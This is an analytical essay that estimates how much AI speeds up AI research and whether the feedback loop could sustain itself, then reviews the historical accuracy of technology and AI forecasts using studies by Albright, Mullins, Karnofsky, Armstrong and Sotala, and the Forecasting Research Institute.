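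Counting code avoids the problem of people misjudging their own speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024, though Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real gain. If coding and a researcher's other work are equally important, and the value of research rises with the square root of each, eight times as much code makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa found that this result hardly changes if one kind of work can replace the other more or less easily than the formula assumes.

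The productivity estimate changes much more if the new code is worth less than the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for each task when they could use AI, although the margin of error was wide. If the same is true at Anthropic, eight times the code represents about 4.4 times as much work, and researchers are 2.1 times as productive. If half of the remaining code is nearly useless, they are only 1.5 times as productive. Kwa's central guess was about 2.5 times, which some colleagues thought put too much weight on a single measure.

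Researchers need a precise definition of uplift before they can compare such estimates. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" means that the company would value its staff's access to AI as much as having them work without AI but four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. This is worth more than four times as many staff, because extra people must coordinate and often duplicate one another's work. Redwood Research prefers this definition to measures such as the share of work that AI does, which don't capture how AI changes what a company chooses to work on. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the actual figure for Mythos Preview at about 1.6, according to Todd.

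Even if a figure for the speedup in labour is correct, AI progress speeds up by less, because research also needs compute. Todd estimated that researchers working 1.6 times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold uplift in labour would less than double the pace of progress.

| Measure | Figures from 2026 | What it doesn't capture |
|---|---|---|
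| Share of code AI writes | Over 80% at Anthropic | The value of the code, and all work other than coding |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Wordier code, and code of little use |
| Self-reported uplift | 1.4–2 times among technical workers; 4 times, then about 12, at Anthropic | People's errors in judging their own speed |
| Labour uplift as others estimate it | Greenblatt 1.6 and Kwa 2.5 for the first half of the year; Cotra about 10 in November | Compute for experiments and training |
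| Pace of capability gains | 1.9 times at Anthropic, or 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method | How much AI caused, and progress on messy tasks |

### Cotra's inference from METR's result

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She started from METR's conclusion that capabilities were improving twice as fast, assumed that AI was the cause, and worked backwards to how much faster the researchers must be working. She reasoned as follows:

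1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms. Training compute was not growing any faster than before, so algorithms had to make up the whole difference. They must have been improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this to between 2 and 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.
2. Better algorithms come from both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so an improvement of 2 to 3 times requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
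3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, it takes more labour than at the start to keep it up. Cotra therefore settled on an uplift of about ten.

Cotra stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower, but noted that her estimate was close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff were reporting. The agreement is some support for both figures, but self-reports have been far too high before, and her calculation multiplies any error in METR's estimate. For example, if capabilities were improving only 1.4 times as fast, then with the compute trends that Genewein and colleagues estimated, algorithms would need to improve about 1.9 times as fast, and the researchers would need to work only about 3.5 times as fast at the start.

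The first step also assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up. Anthropic could have found a better training method through ordinary research, as nostalgebraist suspects. In that case, its algorithms would have improved faster without its researchers working any faster.

Cotra also argued that Anthropic had already passed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this standard. After METR's report, several forecasters moved up their dates for more advanced AI. But even a lasting doubling of the pace would not by itself mean that the feedback loop can sustain itself.

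### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with public data in September 2026, seven weeks before METR's report. They asked how much each extra point on the ECI would have to increase research effort for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Research effort here means everything used to find better algorithms, including human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments.

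The calculation needs two other numbers. The first is the return to R&D, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much a model's score rises when algorithms improve. They estimated from the historical relationship between training compute and the ECI that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

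For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort again without any new staff or machines. Each point must therefore increase effort by about 17 per cent, which compounds to a tripling over seven points. Cunningham and colleagues give the threshold as 15 per cent because they use natural logarithms, in which growth adds up instead of compounding. In their example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop at Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made research about 15 per cent more productive.

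They then compared this with what had happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI had gone from no uplift to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point would have added about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold over 16 points, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold:

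e^(16/6.5) ≈ 11.7

The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained each time efficiency is multiplied by e, or about 2.7.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues considered the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to labour, which is just one part of research effort. If compute for experiments is equally important and stays fixed, making researchers four times as fast only doubles research effort, which lowers the estimate to about 4 per cent per point.

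The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in November is an increase in how fast researchers work, whereas the twelvefold threshold is for research effort, which also depends on compute. If labour and compute have equal weights, researchers who work twelve times as fast increase research effort about 3.5 times, and Cotra's tenfold uplift increases it 3.2 times. To increase research effort twelvefold with the same compute, researchers would have to work more than 130 times as fast. The staff were also reporting on newer internal models, which presumably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the threshold for those models would be higher.

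The threshold is uncertain, mainly because the return to R&D is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but they cite an estimate of tenfold when the later stages of training are included. If effort still tripled each year, that would raise the return from 1 to about 2.1. But the return is lower if effort is growing faster than the model assumes, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The table shows how the threshold changes with the return.

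| Return to R&D | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Rise needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 137-fold |
| 1 | 17% | 12-fold |
| 1.5 | 11% | 5-fold |
| 2.1 | 8% | 3.2-fold |

If the return is 2.1, a real fourfold increase in research effort would put the loop above the threshold, but a fourfold uplift to labour alone would not. If the return is 0.5, roughly what Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for scarce compute implies, no estimate of uplift would bring the loop close to the threshold.

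The 9 per cent is also an average over about a year and a half, and AI probably helped much more towards the end. If AI added nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold increase in effort came with the last eight, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold of 17. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has been rising. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but might be soon.

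### How progress can speed up below the threshold

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose that hiring, new chips and larger training runs would by themselves add 10 points a year to a company's capability score, and that each point gained makes AI useful enough to add another half point. The first 10 points lead to 5 more, those lead to 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20, so the company progresses twice as fast as it would without the loop.

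But the loop only amplifies the effect of the staff and compute the company adds from outside. If the company stopped adding them, progress would fade, with each round of gains half the size of the one before.

A loop of strength s multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s) if s is below 1, the same formula as for the neutrons in Fermi's pile. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, s is the product of the return to R&D, the gain in research effort per point, and the number of points that better algorithms bring. If the fourfold uplift is treated as a fourfold rise in research effort, s is about 0.56, and progress would settle at 2.3 times its pace without AI. If labour counts as half of research effort, s is about 0.28, and progress would settle at 1.4 times that pace. Both multiples fall within the range of METR's estimates, so METR's finding that the pace of progress had doubled is compatible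 with a loop well below the threshold of 1.

A doubled pace is also compatible with a loop above the threshold, because if s were greater than 1, the pace would reach twice its old level before going higher. The formula applies only once the pace has settled, and nobody knows whether Anthropic's has. Cotra's third step describes the evidence to look for, which is how quickly the uplift from AI grows. Ideas get harder to find, so a company needs more and more uplift just to maintain the faster pace. Progress will continue at double speed if the uplift grows only quickly enough to do that, and will keep accelerating if it grows faster.

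### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he used Cunningham and colleagues' model to estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Since the threshold is 1, this puts s between 0.1 and 0.2. If the return to R&D is 1, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would have increased research effort by only about 30 to 65 per cent. This is plausible, because if AI made researchers 1.6 times as fast, as Greenblatt estimated, and labour is half of research effort, effort would have risen by about 26 per cent.

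Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself, but he doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway progress. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that AI's impressive results come with sharply diminishing returns, and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. He still expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

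The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, found the case cogent but thought it rested on many assumptions, and remained agnostic. He also questioned how much the dispute matters in practice, because he expects AI to become far better than humans at most things even without an intelligence explosion.

METR's report is a more direct challenge, though it wasn't written as a reply. Naam argued in late September that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR reported an acceleration less than six weeks later. A loop with s between 0.1 and 0.2 would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent, and would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR measured, then AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That would put s at about 0.4, and the loop would have to be about two and a half times stronger to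 sustain itself.

Naam's estimate could still be right if METR has misjudged what caused the acceleration. If AI accounted for only a fifth of it and reasoning training for most of the rest, s would be about 0.15, in the middle of Naam's range. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on METR's guess of 80 per cent, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that guess.

Future benchmark scores could help decide between these views, but only if the benchmarks can still measure improvement. Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. METR found the same problem in its tests of public models. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If the best models reach the top of the scale, their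 scores will level off even if the feedback loop is getting stronger.

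## How accurate were long-range forecasts of technology?

Measurements of today's feedback loop can't show where it will lead, so any date for an intelligence explosion is a long-range forecast. People often doubt such dates because they believe technology forecasts have always been poor. Several researchers have tested this belief by scoring every forecast in large collections of old predictions, including forgotten ones.

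### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts with backgrounds in industry and universities to rate each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, and a 3 one that had not come true yet but still might. Ratings of 4 and 5 were for predictions that were wrong or that made the experts wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better.

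About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated.

Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields. Those about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, while no other field did better than about 50 per cent. He attributes the difference to trends that Kahn and Wiener could already see in 1967, as computing and communications equipment had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable. Falling costs also allowed more people to experiment with the technology and improve it, which kept the trend going. Albright's explanation is plausible, but he formed it after seeing which field had done best, and his evidence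 comes from a single book.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concluded that they probably meant each innovation had at least a 90 per cent chance, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations and gave some of these odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83 per cent. They must have thought the original hundred were more likely than that. An accuracy of 45 per cent is very poor for such confidence. In tests of general knowledge, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure are usually right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

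### Four hundred forecasts, scored by date

The largest of these studies is Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned it to learn how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on technology, population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. The team could determine the outcomes of 435 of them.

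A forecast succeeded if the event happened within a margin on either side of the predicted date equal to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded. *The Year 2000* did about as well as the rest, with 12 successes out of 32.

The table shows the results for each method with a reasonably large sample.

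| Method | Forecasts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend by judgement | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and simulation games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Forecasts based on numerical trends were significantly more accurate than those from scenarios or experts, but not significantly more accurate than those from models. This seems to support Albright, though the comparison is partly between reports rather than between methods. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single study published by the RAND Corporation in 1964, and all the forecasts that extended trends by judgement came from one NASA report. If RAND's experts chose unusually hard questions, their forecasts could score poorly even if asking experts is a good method.

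Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 successes out of 91. In the other fields, the success rate was between about 30 and 41 per cent, and technology was near the top at 37. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts, at 36 and 34 per cent. But the scoring rule allowed an error of three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one, so the similar rates don't show that the distant future is as easy to predict as the near future. In earlier studies, the same group had found that technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-range ones.

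Mullins concluded that every method was better than guessing, which her team calculated would succeed 21 per cent of the time, but the statistical test doesn't support her conclusion. It could only detect methods significantly worse than guessing, and it found none. In the 423 forecasts left after the team removed 12 extreme misses, the experts succeeded 17 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a guesser would.

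### Military technology

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a much more favourable result. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), they assessed forecasts that various writers made after the Soviet Union collapsed about military technology in 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned vehicles and electronic warfare. They judged the forecasts' accuracy "quite high" by several measures. In a later summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put it at 76 per cent or better, depending on what counts as accurate. They also found large, statistically significant differences in accuracy between forecasts about gathering and processing information and forecasts about other technologies.

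Part of the reason may be that armies acquire equipment slowly. Kott explained in War on the Rocks that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to go from a concept to a system soldiers can use, and that the underlying science takes another ten years or more before that. Much of what armies would be using in 2020 was therefore probably already in laboratories or planning documents when the forecasters wrote, and an informed writer could get a lot right by describing it. Forecasters of a technology that nobody has begun to build don't have this advantage.

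### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

These studies put accuracy at 35, 45 and 76 per cent, but the figures are not comparable, because each study used different forecasts and defined success differently. Luke Muehlhauser, who had asked for Mullins's study, reviewed the subject for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises. He had found that defenders of long-range forecasting usually list a few old predictions that now look prescient, while critics list a few that failed badly.

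Scoring every forecast in a collection avoids this selection, but many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, RAND's experts predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew throughout that period and for decades afterwards, so when the prediction came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

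Few forecasters gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Getting half of your predictions right is a good result if you gave each one an even chance, but a terrible one if you were 90 per cent sure. Researchers can also rarely tell how hard the predictions were. Predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion, for example, is too easy to show any skill. To measure difficulty, researchers would need to know what ordinary educated people expected at the time, or what a simple extension of the trend would have predicted, and they seldom have either. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the guessing rate in Mullins's study.

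He also thought nobody should draw major conclusions from that study, because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. If somebody predicted that a city would have 5 million people in 2000, and its population levelled off at 4.95 million, the forecast would be off by only about 1 per cent but would count as a failure because the population never reached 5 million.

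The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers and recording their probabilities. His results are the source of the popular claim that expert predictions are no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. Most of Tetlock's questions also concerned politics and economics over five years or less, which are different from questions about whether a decades-old technological trend will continue.

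### The record of famous futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, thought the record of past futurists was good enough to justify taking forecasts about AI seriously. To test this, he had the research firm Arb score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. He chose them because they had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right about it. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

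Arb collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed that the author was looking as far ahead as in his dated predictions. Karnofsky left the in-between cases out of his percentages. The last column gives the percentages with those cases counted as wrong.

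| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without the ambiguous cases | Share right if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. On the hardest predictions, excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

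Karnofsky considered Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He argued that past futurists were often overconfident, but that this doesn't mean they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) summed up Arb's own view that the writers were neither great nor terrible at prediction.

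Critics who grade predictions strictly as written think this is much too generous. They count near misses as wrong and give no credit for predicting that an existing trend will grow somewhat. They don't score statements that something "may well" happen, because these can't turn out false. Well-known professional futurists do very badly by this standard. The physicist Michio Kaku gets about 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon about 10. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would do considerably better than that, but worse than in Karnofsky's figures.

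Graders can score the same prediction very differently. Around 1950, Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb at first marked this as right, apparently because planes have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant central computers actively flying the planes. The person who had collected Arb's data agreed to change the score to ambiguous, which would exclude the prediction from Heinlein's percentage, though the reader still called it "a full miss".

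Other entries in Arb's spreadsheet raise similar doubts. In 1986 Clarke predicted that AI would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" in 2019. Arb scored this as "not right but not totally wrong", so Karnofsky left it out of his percentage, though a strict grader would count it as a miss. Arb gave Clarke full marks for saying that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, despite noting that the remark was almost too vague to mean anything. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model rescore some of Asimov's predictions by the same rules. On the ten that matched Arb's list, the model agreed with Arb's score for seven, and it was generally harsher.

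Counting the ambiguous cases as misses lowers the three writers' combined score only from 44 to 37 per cent, so most of the dispute must be about which statements to score and how literally to read them. There is also no agreed standard for a good score. A success rate of 40 per cent would be excellent for detailed predictions that few people believed at the time, since most such predictions fail, but poor for safe ones. Arb's difficulty ratings address this, though they are guesses, made with hindsight, about what people once found obvious.

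Karnofsky's choice of writers may also have favoured his conclusion. A reader suggested that science fiction with a ridiculous picture of the future doesn't become a classic. If so, the "Big Three" owe some of their fame to predicting well.

### Kurzweil's 86 per cent

Ray Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate. Of the 147, he counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were a year or two out.

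Independent judges have been much less generous. Karnofsky describes two projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Judges rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For the 2019 predictions, 52 per cent of the verdicts were an outright "false", and unfavourable verdicts outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one. Another list of his predictions scored 4 out of 59, or 7 per cent, under strict grading. Karnofsky placed Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", with some notable successes but too much optimism about the speed of change.

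Kurzweil relied on trends, an approach that Albright's results seem to support. But he often assumed that a trend would speed up without examining what was driving it. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. If that continued, the average person's remaining lifespan would never run out. The actual increase was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide increase came from poorer countries reducing early deaths, which does little to extend the longest lives.

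### Which forecasts did better, and were the errors early or late?

The feature with the best support is a steady, measurable trend in the technology itself. It fits the success of both computing in Albright's study and numerical trends in Mullins's. But trends end, as the rise in airliner speeds did. Airliners became much faster in the first half of the twentieth century, and in 1986 Clarke still expected everyday passengers to fly at twice the speed of sound in 2019. Around 2000, chip engineers already knew that shrinking transistors would soon stop making processors faster at the old rate, while many futurists assumed the old rate would continue. A forecaster therefore needs to know why a trend has lasted and what might stop it, as well as how long it has lasted.

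Forecasters' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Kahn and Wiener were very sure of a list of forecasts, but fewer than half proved correct, and Kurzweil rates his own record far higher than anyone else does. Kott and Perconti's results suggest that forecasts are more accurate when the technology is already in development, though nobody has tested this directly.

Mullins reports that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. For most methods, the average error in either direction was less than a year and a half. RAND's experts were the exception. The events they predicted happened about six years sooner than they expected. That figure is unreliable because some of the things they predicted seem to have already existed. For instance, they expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942.

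But these averages include only the 236 of the 423 forecasts whose events eventually happened. The rest have no measured error. Some of them concerned quantities, such as a population, that took another course. Others predicted inventions that still hadn't appeared by 2018, so their dates were too early, often by decades. Including those cases would tilt the record towards forecasts that were too early. Kurzweil's predictions erred in the same direction, as did many of the science-fiction writers' predictions about space. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983, but by then only two landers had worked there for more than a few seconds.

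## How accurate were forecasts of AI progress?

Several founders of AI wrongly expected machines to match people before 2000. Since about 2022, forecasters' usual mistake has been to underestimate AI progress, at least in how well AI would do on tests.

### Early optimism

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could. Minsky admitted in 1966 that it was hard to say how close the threshold for self-improvement was, but a year later he wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

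Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but Good's forecast was less wrong than Simon's, which gave no odds. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

The field as a whole seems to have been more cautious than these men, its most famous members. The six predictions made before 1980 in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up collection of public predictions, probably gave systematically earlier dates than later predictions did. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed a larger group of computer scientists in the early 1970s, their median date was further off than in most surveys since 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical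 and Contemporary AI Predictions*.

Public predictions of AI progress are probably biased toward early dates for two reasons. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work in the field, and predictions about the near future are more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates the first bias at around two decades and the second at less than one decade.

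### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

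The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Forecasters most often expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after they made the prediction. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34 per cent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). The fifteen predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anybody else at predicting AI. They also found little support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

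Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect the forecasts to be inaccurate. Experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as chess players do, but someone predicting human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. Some forecasters also gave no argument. Armstrong and Sotala say a 1962 prediction by Good, for example, rested only on his feelings.

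The comparison between experts and others was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column for how each person reached a date, which listed "expert authority" as one of eight methods. The same person could therefore count as an expert for one prediction and a non-expert for another, as happened with Good, Kurzweil and three others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, this time by the forecaster's field.

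| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although each contains few predictions. People working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers, as one would expect if optimists choose that work. The clustering persists in most groups, but is weaker among AI researchers in general.

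Armstrong and Sotala showed in 2012 that the dates people had given for the arrival of AI contained little information, though such dates could still be right by luck. Their data can't show that AI will always be twenty years away, because most of the recent predictions in the collection haven't come due. A 2012 prediction that AI was twenty years away, for example, doesn't come due until 2032.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the latter was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved, though the age of the hypothesis suggested that a proof was not imminent. AI helped prove it in November 2026, fourteen years after their paper. Predicting AI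 progress is harder still, because forecasters don't know which insights are missing, or whether any are.

### Underestimates since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

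| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four errors are related, since better language models would raise all four results together. Both groups greatly overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts by more, so the forecasters weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that every trend would continue.

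The Institute has since run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's AI agents solved one in September 2026. The forecast was respectable, but it covered some fifteen years and the problem was solved in the second.

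The panel's errors on programming were easier to measure. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the hardest set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but no more than one each. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages make it seem.

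By spring 2026 the panellists had raised their expectations, but these were still too low. They predicted what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, at a success rate of 80 per cent instead of the usual 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By then the superforecasters had become less cautious than the experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the 80 per cent success rate by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

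Todd (2026) ranked groups of forecasters by how well they had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

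Todd scored his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. Most AI researchers would have thought even that too high. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054.

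He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise at first. While a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a score that has gone from 2 to 4 per cent is more likely, once it reaches 10, to go to 20 than to 12.

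The first of these errors was avoidable. At the beginning of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40 per cent. The actual score was 40.7, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd had more information and was forecasting for a year later, but his figure was lower. The 421 were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They overestimated the score on one programming benchmark (88 per cent, against an actual 80.9) and underestimated scores on tests of hacking and of using a computer. They were mostly young AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who expected fast progress were therefore much better at predicting that year's benchmark scores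 than the panels of experts were at predicting the next year's.

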